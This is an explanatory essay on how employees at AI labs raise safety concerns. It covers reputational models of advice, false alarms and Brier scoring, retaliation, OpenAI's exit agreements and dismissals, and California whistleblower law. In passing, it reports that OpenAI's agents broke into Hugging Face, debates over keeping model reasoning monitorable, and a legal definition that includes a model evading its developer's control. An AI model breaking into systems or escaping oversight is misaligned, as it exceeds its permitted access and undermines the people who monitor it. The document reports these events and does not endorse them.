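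It can also help if the decision maker suspects employees of bias in both directions. Some may want to slow every launch, while others hold shares and want every launch to go ahead. If the decision maker suspects both equally, staying silent no longer makes an adviser look unbiased, so an honest adviser can report what she saw. Morris warns that this result holds only when there are two possible signals. With more, advisers tend to report closer to the middle of the scale.

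Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, show that the prediction can reverse, with unbiased experts deliberately taking the unpopular position for the sake of their reputation. Something similar might happen at a lab if staff suspected that anyone who never objected was protecting a launch bonus. Employees would then have a reason to raise doubts they didn't hold.

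If recipients ignored a reporter's record, honest people would have nothing to fear from speaking up, but by Morris's account recipients would lose two benefits. Biased advisers exaggerate less when people will remember what they said, and decision makers learn over time whom to trust. Depending on the circumstances, these benefits may or may not outweigh the loss from honest advisers keeping quiet.

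### Shading a report towards what others expect

Wanting to look competent can also silence employees, even if nobody doubts their motives. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies an expert who cares only about seeming well informed. An evaluator hears her report, later learns the truth, and judges her ability by comparing the two.

Suppose an engineer's checks give the right answer 80 percent of the time, and she is checking for a danger that has a 10 percent chance of being real. A positive result raises that chance to only about 31 percent, so she is still more likely to be right if she reports that all is well. If she wants to look accurate, she will therefore report that all is well whatever her check shows.

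In this simple version of the model, experts can report honestly only if the initial probability q lies in the range

(1 − E)/2 ≤ q ≤ (1 + E)/2,

where E is the expert's average ability on a scale from 0, for someone who is guessing, to 1, for someone who is always right. A check that is right 80 percent of the time corresponds to an E of 0.6, which gives a range from 20 to 80 percent. In effect, she warns only if she thinks a danger is more likely than not. The right threshold for the company may be 1 percent, so it would hear nothing about most of the rare dangers that its own staff had noticed.

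Giving a probability doesn't solve the problem in this model. If the engineer writes "31 percent", the evaluator can work out that her check was positive, and he will think less of her ability if no danger appears. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that suitable payments could restore honest reports when others can verify what the expert said. They also find that experts who know their own ability may exaggerate when the evaluator expects them to report their overall estimate, because more able people tend to hold more extreme beliefs. A confident newcomer who wants to impress might therefore warn too strongly.

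In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the theory in a laboratory with people whose reports affected their reputation for being well informed. Participants were more likely to tell the truth when the outcome was more uncertain, and when the people judging them assumed that reporters always told the truth. Safety staff often have to report when everyone already expects the model to pass, which makes honesty harder.

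The pressure can also build during a meeting. A companion article, *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006), extends the theory to experts who speak in turn. Suppose three reviewers each have a check that is right 80 percent of the time, and the chance of a danger starts at 50 percent. One reviewer says the model is safe, which lowers the chance to 20 percent, and a second agrees, which lowers it to about 6 percent. The third reviewer's check indicates danger, but this raises the chance only to 20 percent. She would probably look wrong if she said so, so she agrees with the others. The head of safety hears three reassurances but learns nothing from the third, because the third reviewer would have said the same whatever her check had shown.

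A manager's known opinion can have a similar effect. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) studies firms in which supervisors judge performance subjectively. In the basic model, as the blog post *Why Yes Men* explains it, a boss has a rough estimate of some quantity and wants an employee to work hard at producing a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true value, the boss can reward the employee only for coming close to his own estimate. An employee who can guess that estimate then has a reason to shift his answer towards it.

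An engineer who puts a danger at 20 percent might report 10 percent if she knows her manager believes it is 5 percent, or 30 percent if he fears it is 40 percent. Employees would therefore warn too little under a confident manager and too much under an anxious one. The effect disappears if employees don't know what the manager thinks, or if the truth comes out later and the firm rewards employees for matching it. A manager who wants an honest estimate should therefore ask for it before giving his own. Prendergast finds that firms may do better to give up incentive pay to keep their employees honest.

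Park, Westphal and Stern argue in *Set up for a Fall* (2011) that flattery and conformity from colleagues can make chief executives overconfident in their strategic judgement. Executives who have heard only agreement may then doubt a later warning, even though it is the first honest opinion they have heard.

### Harms that a warning prevents

Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that an expert's report doesn't affect the outcome or what the evaluator can learn about it. This assumption fails when a company acts on a safety warning, because if the company averts the danger, the warning can look like a false alarm.

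Suppose a company receives 100 warnings, of which 36 are right, and acts on all of them. It prevents 36 accidents and delays work unnecessarily 64 times. Someone who counted only accidents would conclude that all 100 warnings were false. A company that judged warnings this way would trust the people who gave good ones less the more reliably it acted on them. In the earlier example, a head of safety who made this mistake about a single correct warning would cut his confidence in a careful reporter from 70 to 23 percent, and after two such mistakes he would be almost certain that she was an alarmist.

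OpenAI faces the same difficulty when it refers ChatGPT users to the police. If an officer's visit persuades a user to give up a planned attack, the company sees a referral and no attack, just as it would if the user had been harmless.

Employees who raise concerns can make the opposite mistake and treat every quiet month as proof that their warnings worked. Nobody can refute an employee's claim that disaster would have struck if she hadn't spoken, so counting quiet months in her favour is no better as a measure of her judgement. A fair measure has to use evidence that could have counted against her.

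The head of safety should start with what the engineer claimed in her first warning. She said that the software had cut off 70 answers and that a rerun had about a one-in-five chance of reaching the danger threshold. The first claim was right. The score of 60 doesn't show that the second was wrong, because by her estimate a safe result was four times as likely. He should record that she found a real fault in the test and that the rerun found no danger. If he writes only "false alarm", he will underrate her ability to find faulty tests, which she is asking him to rely on two months later.

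If the company added a safeguard before anyone repeated the test, staff can sometimes find out what would have happened without it by running the test on the earlier version of the model. When this is impossible, they should record the warning as "unresolved". An unresolved warning should still count for something, as the table above shows, but not as a proven false alarm.

After a number of warnings, a company can score the probabilities themselves. A standard method is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and a lower score is better. Suppose an engineer gives a 20 percent chance of danger in five cases, and one of them turns out to be dangerous. Her score is

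(0.8² + 4 × 0.2²) / 5 = 0.16.

She would have scored 0.80 by calling all five certain, or 0.20 by calling all five impossible. Her 20 percent estimates scored better than either, even though four of her five warnings did not come true.

Five cases are too few to tell a good judge from a lucky one, and most employees will never raise even five serious concerns. A company could build up a record faster by asking staff for predictions about small matters, such as whether a rerun will change a score by more than five points. It should also count the problems people missed, because otherwise an employee who never warns about anything will have a perfect record.

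### How people respond to false tornado warnings

Tornado forecasts allow a cleaner test of whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings, because a warning can't prevent a tornado. About 75 percent of US tornado warnings are false alarms, according to Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019).

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used a statistical model of casualties from 1986 onwards and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the country where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths. A survey study published in 2015 also found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action.

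According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, forecasters' skill hasn't changed in recent years, but they have adopted "a higher threshold for warning". As a result, they raise fewer false alarms, but they also miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms still has merit, because a tornado is more likely to kill people in an area with a high false-alarm rate.

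Lim and colleagues found no such effect when they surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States in four rounds. Neither the actual false-alarm rate in a person's county nor the number of warnings there predicted whether that person would take protective action. Residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their impressions of how often alarms were false were unrelated to the actual rates. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to act. Perhaps people who pay close attention to the weather notice more false alarms and also take more precautions.

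The studies measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries. These matter most, but they also depend on the storm's strength and the kind of homes it hits, and a statistical model can adjust only for recorded differences. In surveys, people describe their own responses, but they may overstate how sensibly they behave. LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting experiment slightly supports doubts about the effect, because a modest cut in false alarms didn't significantly improve how people responded.

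None of these people were judging a colleague. The residents in Lim's surveys didn't know how often warnings in their county were false, so that record couldn't have affected how they judged a new one. The head of safety knows exactly who delayed the last launch and judges that person's next warning accordingly. One remembered false alarm may therefore damage an engineer's credibility more than one false siren damages the weather service's. But the head of safety can also check the new warning himself by opening the engineer's logs, while a family with a tornado approaching has no way to check the siren.

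### How often workplace reports prove right

Records from company hotlines are closer to the engineer's situation. NAVEX, which runs Anthropic's anonymous reporting system, collects them from its customers. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) draws on 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. At the median organisation, investigators substantiated (found at least partly correct) 44 percent of the allegations on which they reached a finding, down from 46 percent in 2024.

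The substantiation rate ranged from 8 to 83 percent across organisations, excluding the highest and lowest tenth. With all organisations pooled, investigators substantiated 69 percent of allegations about product quality and safety and 64 percent of those about health and safety, but only 16 percent of those about retaliation. Recipients at these companies would therefore be wrong to assume that most safety complaints are groundless.

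At the median organisation, investigators substantiated 50 percent of reports from people who gave their names and 34 percent of anonymous ones. Anonymous reporters may be less careful, but investigators also find it harder to ask them questions. In 2025, anonymous reporters at the median organisation returned to the system to follow up on 31 percent of their reports.

Anonymity also prevents a recipient from taking a reporter's record into account. In the earlier example, if the recipient couldn't connect an anonymous warning with any other, he would think it 36 percent likely to be true. This helps a reporter who has raised two false alarms, because he would otherwise put her next warning at 19 percent, but it hurts one with a long record of good judgement, whose warnings might merit 64 percent.

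The engineer would most like to know whether people who have reported before are more or less likely to be right. NAVEX's chapter on substantiation doesn't separate repeat reporters from first-time ones, so its rates can't be used to tell. Even if someone published the two rates, they would be hard to compare, because people whose first report went well may be more willing to make another, and people whose problem nobody fixed may report the same thing again. A company could learn more by removing the reporter's history from a random half of its files before investigators read them. If investigators substantiated more of the repeat reporters' claims in those files than in the rest, knowing about past alarms had probably biased them against these reporters.

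The 44 percent figure has other limits. NAVEX leaves out cases that investigators closed for lack of information. If a company received 100 reports, substantiated 33, rejected 42 and couldn't settle 25, its rate would be 33 out of 75, or 44 percent, even though it had confirmed only a third of the reports. Many of the reports also concern how colleagues treat each other, which investigators can often establish by asking witnesses, but no witness can tell them what an unreleased model would have done. AI labs could publish their own figures, but AIWI credited none of them with doing so when it rated their transparency.

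### When to warn again

A reporter should repeat a warning when something has changed that could affect the decision, usually new evidence, a missed deadline or a change in the decision itself. Otherwise, sending the same message to the same person again gives them no new reason to act.

Suppose the engineer's second concern is about a test of whether the model can break into computer networks. On 17 May she reports that the test gave the model out-of-date tools, which may have lowered its score. Because of her earlier false alarm, the head of safety puts the chance of a real problem at 22 percent. He limits the model's new network features to 200 vetted customers until the test team repeats the test, which it promises to do by 11 June.

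New evidence would justify writing again before that date. If a colleague runs an independent check that is four times as likely to come out positive when there is a real problem as when there isn't, a positive result would raise the probability from 22 to about 53 percent. For a first-time reporter, the same result would have raised it from 36 to about 70 percent. The engineer would add very little by rereading the same log herself. A reporter with a damaged record can still make a strong case, but she has to rely more on evidence that others can check.

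If 11 June passes without a rerun, she can report the new fact that the company hasn't done what it promised. Anyone can confirm this, so she doesn't need to persuade anyone that the model is dangerous. She should ask for a new date and for the limit on customers to stay in place until then. If she gets no answer, she should go to the next person up instead of sending the head of safety a third copy.

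The same evidence can justify a halt after the release plan changes, even if it didn't before. If only 200 vetted customers will get the features, missing a real problem might be only twice as bad as a needless delay. Waiting then makes sense only if the chance of a problem is above 33 percent. The engineer's evidence puts it at 22 percent, so the head of safety could reasonably let the limited release go ahead. If the product team then decides to offer the features to everyone, missing the problem might be 99 times as bad as a needless delay. The threshold falls to 1 percent, so the engineer's evidence now supports a halt.

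If she instead sent the May message again every Monday, the head of safety would learn nothing more about the test. If he believed that alarmists were more likely to nag, he would also trust her less each time. And he would be more likely to miss a message that contained something new.

Some people would object that busy executives forget, and that employees who turned out to be right often had to repeat themselves. Most of the whistleblowers in Transformer's account had raised their concerns informally more than once. One reminder is reasonable if an employee has had no reply, because she can't know whether the executive has read her message. A new head of safety should also hear the concern, since he hasn't yet considered it. Otherwise, she can avoid nagging by asking in her first message when the executive will look at the matter again, then writing on that date.

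When she writes again, she should begin with what has changed. She should also mention the earlier false alarm herself, since he will be thinking of it. If the test team misses its deadline and the product team plans to remove the limit, she might send this.

> On 17 May I reported that the network test used out-of-date tools. You limited the release to 200 customers until a rerun, which was due today. The test team hasn't started it, and the product team plans to open the release to everyone on Monday. Please keep the limit until we have a result. I have no new evidence about the model itself. When I warned you about the biology test in March, the fault was real but the rerun found no danger, and the same could happen here.

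## What raising a concern costs the employee

An engineer who asks the head of safety to hold back a product may lose her standing with him, her job, shares in the company, her next promotion, or the goodwill of colleagues whose bonuses depend on the launch. She may also need a lawyer. She takes these risks herself, though nearly all the benefit of a correct warning goes to other people.

### What employees stand to lose

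Estimates of how often employers retaliate vary widely. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) cites research from 1996 that found rates between 6 and 38 percent. Those figures are older than any AI lab. Calculating a rate for the labs would require counting everyone who raised a concern there and recording what happened to them afterwards.

When a lab dismisses an employee, she loses her salary and usually any unvested shares, which she hasn't yet worked long enough to own. A manager can also keep her on but leave her out of interesting projects without recording a reason. In Burris's studies, leaders rated people who challenged existing practice as worse performers, so an employee's career can stall even if nobody means to punish her for raising a concern.

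An employee who hires a lawyer to pursue a retaliation complaint has to pay even if the complaint fails. Between 2006 and 2016, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which handles retaliation complaints under many federal laws, decided 27,921 cases and dismissed 56 percent of them, according to figures that Mechtenberg and colleagues quote. A dismissal doesn't prove that the employer behaved well.

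### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 OpenAI drew criticism for a little-known policy on departing employees. They had to sign an agreement not to disparage the company to keep their vested equity, the shares they already owned, according to The Information, a technology news site. Transformer reported that Kokotajlo, who left that April, said he gave up equity so he could criticise OpenAI later. Whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate, and OpenAI has since removed the policy.

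An employee who refused to sign risked losing pay for work she had already done. Those with the most equity had the most to lose, and they had often been there longest and knew the most. The policy also applied just as employees were leaving, when they no longer had to worry about their standing with a manager. Before the policy became public, an outsider might have taken former employees' silence as a sign that they had few complaints, when some may have been protecting their savings.

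### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. The Information, which broke the story, said it was unclear what the two had leaked.

Aschenbrenner, who worked on the team that Sutskever and Leike led, later said in a podcast interview that he had sent the board a memo about weaknesses in the company's security. He said the board then pressed the leadership about it, the leadership was very unhappy with him, and human resources gave him an official warning (Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*). According to the commentary *OpenAI 8 the right to warn*, he also said human resources had called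 his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive.

OpenAI dismissed him several months later. By his account, the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on future safety and security measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback (NDTV). He said that sharing documents this way was normal practice at the time, and that the company told him it would have given him only a warning for it if he had not also written the security memo.

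In both accounts, he shared something with outsiders, but the accounts differ on whether it was sensitive and whether the memo counted against him. If his account is right, OpenAI retaliated even if he also broke a rule, because the memo was the reason he was dismissed rather than warned. The public has only his word for what the company told him. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, which would include him. Izmailov also lost his job over an alleged leak. If Izmailov had not sent the board a similar memo, his dismissal would suggest that an alleged leak was enough by itself.

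### The dismissals of October 2026

Around 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, while it investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Balesni was trying to get AI companies to commit to preserving monitorability, people's ability to follow what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. Wang had co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and had signed a letter calling for slower AI development.

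The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The three researchers had raised concerns inside the company about possible new model designs that would be more capable but harder to monitor. Korbak had also argued that METR would get too little access. On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak.

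OpenAI's security staff called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher working with METR, and wanted to see the employees' chats with him on the messaging app Signal. Some of the researchers had set these messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them. Greenblatt and the three researchers deny leaking confidential information.

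The three fired researchers each said OpenAI gave them a different reason. Korbak wrote that the company cited how he had communicated with METR, without giving details or putting anything in writing, although "talking to METR was my job" (Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Balesni said he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's email. OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting, and she said she had asked IT to remove it once she no longer needed it. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

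On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that they had followed the company's norms at the time, and that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was under way. They said their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If "conduct that was considered normal last month" could lead to dismissal, they argued, everyone at OpenAI would have to guess what was acceptable.

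The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company and to avoid changes that would make models harder to monitor. It also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Balesni wrote separately that the dismissals were "pretextual", meaning the stated reasons concealed the real one.

OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express printed in full in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the breach went beyond what their letter described. It said the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that it forgave good-faith mistakes. It gave no details,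 saying it generally keeps employment matters private. OpenAI also told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ).

OpenAI later told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak replied that disappearing messages were a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to shut out independent evaluators. OpenAI's November agreement with four evaluators makes a complete shutout less likely, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share from an earlier pilot. California's lawsuit that month alleges an internal culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety (California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction,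 Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*), a claim no court has tested.

Outsiders cannot determine whether the three broke a clear rule, or whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone who did the same things but had never raised a concern. The timing gives the company some support, because the three had argued about monitorability for months and lost their jobs only after a leak investigation. But a company looking for a pretext might also wait for such an investigation. The lack of written reasons supports the researchers' suspicion, as does the dismissal of three outspoken colleagues on the same day for what seem to be different reasons. However, investigators who search several people's phones and accounts may find several different breaches.

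Both sides could be partly right if the three broke a rule and their objections made the company less willing to forgive it. To find out, someone would need to read the policy as it stood in August, the permission Balesni says he had to talk to Greenblatt, and the investigation file. They would also need to know how OpenAI treated other employees who used disappearing messages for work.

The remaining staff have to decide whether to speak up without knowing any of this. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody has counted how many employees share that fear. But an employee who can't tell whether OpenAI punished a leak or an opinion has reason to be more careful about both. The company could therefore discourage warnings even if its account is true.

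### What surveys and interviews can add

An anonymous survey that AIWI developed with Coventry University could show how common this fear is among employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI. It covers what concerns employees could raise, what stops them, and how their companies evaluate concerns. AIWI was still collecting answers in June 2026 and had not posted results on the survey's page, though it planned to publish a report.

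Employees choose whether to take part in the survey, so those with a bad experience may be more likely to answer and the most frightened less likely. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI says it does not compare companies. The results may therefore show which obstacles employees mention most, but probably not how often a particular lab retaliates.

In AIWI's earlier interviews, which are anecdotal, one insider expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. The insider may have seen this happen to a colleague or only imagined it, and we can't tell from one comment how many others agree. But it suggests that counting dismissals would miss part of what employees fear.

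### Two employees with the same evidence

Suppose two engineers read the same log, and both put the chance of a serious danger at 20 percent. Each would pay $100,000 to have a real danger dealt with, and each thinks she has a 10 percent chance of losing her job if she speaks up. One has savings and could find similar work quickly, so losing the job would cost her $50,000. The other would lose unvested shares and a work visa, which together are worth $400,000 to her.

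An engineer who thinks only about these amounts will speak when

p × V > r × L,

where p is the probability of danger, V is what she would pay to have it dealt with, r is the chance of reprisal and L is her loss. For both engineers the left side is $20,000. The right side is $5,000 for the engineer with savings, who speaks, and $40,000 for the other, who stays silent. Their personal thresholds are 5 and 40 percent, while the company's threshold in the earlier examples was 1 percent.

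The same rule shows what happens across a whole company. Suppose employees have 100 concerns, split equally between people in the two engineers' positions. Sixty of the concerns have a 3 percent chance of being right, 30 have a 20 percent chance and 10 have a 50 percent chance, with the same mix in both groups. On average, about 13 of the 100 involve a real danger.

| Chance of losing the job | Reports | Real dangers reported | Share of reports that are right |
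|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 12.8 | 13% |
| 2% | 70 | 11.9 | 17% |
| 10% | 25 | 8.0 | 32% |

At a 10 percent risk, the company no longer hears about 4.8 of the 12.8 real dangers. The recipient may still think the system works well, because nobody reports the weakest concerns and nearly a third of the warnings he gets are right. Three of the missed dangers are among concerns with a 20 percent chance of being right, held by employees without enough savings to take the risk. Their colleagues with savings report equally strong concerns.

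A company with a higher threshold, such as 10 percent, would be glad to lose the 60 weakest concerns but would still miss 15 that it wanted to hear. Personal risk is a poor filter because it depends on an employee's finances as well as her evidence. The table also shows that reducing the risk creates more work for the recipient, who has to examine 70 reports instead of 25 to learn of about four more dangers.

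### Why few reports may mean intimidation

If a team sends no reports, it may have no problems, or its members may be afraid to report them. Suppose that one team in five has a serious problem, that someone reports it 80 percent of the time in an open team and 10 percent of the time in a frightened one, and that nobody raises false alarms. Silence then lowers the chance of a problem from 20 percent to about 5 percent in an open team, but only to about 18 percent in a frightened one, so a frightened team's silence provides almost no evidence of safety.

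*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models how this fear arises. A monitor knows whether someone is misbehaving and can tell an authority, which decides whether to intervene. The wrongdoer can threaten to punish the monitor if the authority intervenes. If the authority intervenes only after a report, the wrongdoer can infer from any intervention that the monitor reported them. An authority that responds too closely to reports can therefore deter people from reporting.

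A manager who wants to hide a problem can threaten to punish someone on the team severely if there is an investigation. If everyone believes him, nobody reports the problem, no investigation takes place and he never has to carry out the threat, so an outsider would see no complaints and no reprisals.

Whoever handles reports can weaken a manager's threat to retaliate by sometimes intervening when nobody has reported anything. Suppose a company has 100 teams, and employees in 10 of them report a problem. If the company reviews only those 10, every manager under review knows that someone reported. If it also reviews 30 of the other 90 at random, only a quarter of its reviews follow a report. If managers then punished their staff after every review, three-quarters of the punished teams would have reported nothing. Employees would also gain less from staying silent, because their team might be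 reviewed anyway.

An AI lab could protect employees who report concerns by rerunning a random selection of safety tests before each launch. If the biology test were rerun, a manager couldn't tell whether an engineer had complained about it. The reruns would take time, but some would also find faults that nobody had noticed. Under the model, an authority could also protect reporters by ignoring some reports. Ignoring a report about a weapons test would be hard to defend, so extra random checks are the better option.

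### An experiment on protecting reporters

Mechtenberg and colleagues tested in a laboratory what happens when people who report misconduct can't lose their jobs. Their main comparison involved 240 people, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg. Over 30 rounds, participants played an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a third party. The employer could break a rule for profit and harm the third party. The employee could ask the prosecutor to investigate, and an investigation always revealed the truth. The employer could then replace the employee, except in versions of the game that protected employees who had reported.

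Employees were either more or less productive than their possible replacements. When employees had no protection, employers dismissed 30 percent of the more productive ones who reported, compared with 1 percent of those who didn't, even though each of these dismissals cost the employer money. Employers dismissed almost all of the less productive employees, whether or not they reported.

Protection changed how employees and prosecutors behaved. The first two rows give both kinds of employee equal weight.

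| | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Employees reported an employer who broke the rule | 70% | 93% |
| Employees reported an employer who did not | 19% | 60% |
| Prosecutors investigated after a report | 93% | 65% |

Protection brought in more sound reports and many more unsound ones, and prosecutors investigated a smaller share of the reports. When investigations opened without a report are included, prosecutors appear to have caught about 71 percent of rule-breaking without protection and 62 percent with it. Neither detection nor deterrence improved, although the theory had predicted that both would.

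The prosecutors' caution makes some sense. They gained 10 points by investigating a guilty employer and lost 20 by investigating an innocent one, so an investigation was worthwhile only if the chance of guilt was above two-thirds. If 40 percent of employers broke the rule, a reported employer had a 72 percent chance of being guilty without protection but only 51 percent with it. However, Mechtenberg and colleagues ran further versions of the experiment and found that unsound reports could not fully explain the prosecutors' weaker response.

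A safety team would face different stakes. If its threshold for acting were 1 percent, it should act on a report that has a 51 percent chance of being right. The extra unsound reports would still take up its time, and they would do the most harm if recipients began to ignore reports in general, as the prosecutors did.

The experiment probably exaggerates how many unsound reports protection would bring to a lab. Anyone who filed a report was guaranteed to keep her job, while less productive employees who didn't file were almost certain to lose theirs. Among these less productive employees, 81 percent reported employers who had done nothing wrong. Labs don't offer such a guarantee, and OpenAI's policy lets managers keep giving honest criticism after a report. But unsound reports also rose from 14 to 38 percent among productive employees, whose jobs were safe if they kept quiet, so fear of losing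 a job can't explain all of them.

### Ways to lower the cost

Anonymity offers weak protection in a small team. It works better when many people could have seen the problem or when the company also runs random checks.

A joint report spreads the risk. A manager can dismiss one engineer fairly easily, but if he dismisses all five people who understand a test, he can't finish the project. The letter from the three dismissed researchers mentions a petition for slower AI development that 394 OpenAI employees signed, and a company could hardly dismiss so many at once. Large numbers protect people best when the employees are expressing a general opinion, because often only two or three people know about a particular fault.

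Several reports can also be weaker evidence than they seem. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) studies a person in power who may abuse several people, each of whom can accuse him. If the punishment is severe and more accusations make a conviction more likely, he has a reason not to abuse a second person after the first. Someone he has abused can therefore expect fewer other accusations than someone he hasn't. Since accusers want to speak only if others will, their reports depend on what they expect others to do and may be very weak evidence of what happened. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) finds the same problem when the penalty is severe and a court adds accusations together to decide whether someone committed at least one unspecified offence.

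This applies when a manager presses one engineer at a time to drop a finding. It applies less well to a faulty test, because everyone who opens the log sees the same 70 cut-off answers, so an engineer can expect her colleagues to confirm them. Their signatures would protect her, but would add little evidence if everyone had read the same log.

Under an escrow arrangement, an independent third party holds a report in confidence and releases it only when someone else files a matching one, so nobody has to come forward alone. Suppose four people have noticed the same problem, and each has a 10 percent chance of reporting it openly but a 30 percent chance of using an escrow. The company has a 34 percent chance of receiving at least one open report and a 35 percent chance of receiving a matched pair through the escrow, so the escrow makes almost no difference. With six people, the chances are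 47 percent for open reports and 58 percent for the escrow. With two, they are 19 and 9 percent, so the escrow makes the company less likely to learn of the problem.

An escrow is therefore most useful for conduct that affects many people over months, such as a manager who repeatedly discourages staff from recording bad results. It is a poor choice for an engineer who has four days before a launch and may be the only person to have read the log. She could use an escrow that released her report on a date she chose, even without a match, but that would expose her as the only reporter.

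An employee's own lawyer can explain which reports the law protects and what to do if investigators ask to see her personal phone. This advice can't stop a company from dismissing her, but it may keep her from accidentally breaking a rule and giving the company a separate reason to dismiss her. The engineer with a visa and little money needs the advice more than her colleague does but is less able to pay for it, so free advice would help people in her position more.

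Good records also make it harder for a lab to defend a pretext for retaliation. An employee whose work involves outsiders should ask for written permission that names who she may talk to and what they may discuss. Where the rules are unclear, she can email her manager a description of what she plans to share and wait for approval. Disappearing messages protect her if someone steals her phone, but they also destroy evidence that could clear her.

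An employee loses access to the logs on the day she is dismissed, because they have to stay on the company's systems. Once her lawyer has confirmed that her contract allows it, she can keep a private list, without technical details, of when she raised each concern, with whom, and what they answered. If a manager gives her a reason for a warning or dismissal only in conversation, she can write to him the same day, repeat the reason as she understood it, and ask him to correct any mistakes.

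## Going to regulators, legislators or the public

Suppose the test team never reruns the network test, and neither the head of safety nor the executive above him keeps the limit on customers. The company opens the network features to everyone on Monday 14 June. Based on the engineer's evidence, the chance of a real problem is still 22 percent, and without the limit the threshold for a halt is 1 percent. She can drop the matter or tell someone outside the company.

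### When outside disclosure becomes reasonable

Reporting outside the company is easiest to justify when people inside have had time to act and haven't, and when the outsider can do something they won't. An attorney general can demand documents, a legislator can ask questions at a public hearing, and a journalist can tell customers what they are using. But none of them can rerun the test by Friday, and all know less about the model than the head of safety does, so the engineer needs evidence that someone unfamiliar with the model can follow. She has some, because the company promised in writing to rerun the test by 11 June and then opened the features without doing so.

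She can also estimate what waiting costs. Suppose that, if the problem is real, criminals have a 2 percent chance each month of using the features in an attack that does $1 billion of damage. With a 22 percent chance that the problem is real, each month of delay costs an average of $4.4 million (0.22 × 0.02 × $1 billion), which is a reason not to accept another vague promise from the company. But if an authority took six months to act, the delay would cost about $26 million, so she should keep pressing inside the company after she reports outside it.

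Some employees have good reason to go outside the lab sooner, for example if they could only report internally to the people they are accusing, or if those people might destroy records.

An engineer who reports a concern has less control over the information as the audience widens. A regulator may keep her report confidential, but a journalist decides what to print, and she cannot take back a public statement. Details that help an investigator can also help an attacker, so publishing the instructions that make the model break into a network would spread the danger she wants to prevent. She can explain the attack to an authority and tell the public only that the company skipped a test.

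### What California's laws protect

Two California laws could protect a lab employee who reports a safety concern, and they cover different people. The older one, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee in the state who has reasonable cause to believe that the information she gives a government agency shows a violation of law. SB 53, the frontier AI law, gave labs new legal duties. As Kodama and Chen explain, any employee in California can therefore report, under section 1102.5, that her company broke its published safety framework, made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or failed to tell the state about a critical safety incident. Companies must report such incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

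SB 53's own whistleblower section also protects reports of a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, but only if they come from covered employees, the risk staff who may also use the anonymous internal process. These employees need reasonable cause to believe that the risk poses a specific and substantial danger. The statute, published on FindLaw, lets them report it to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority.

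A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

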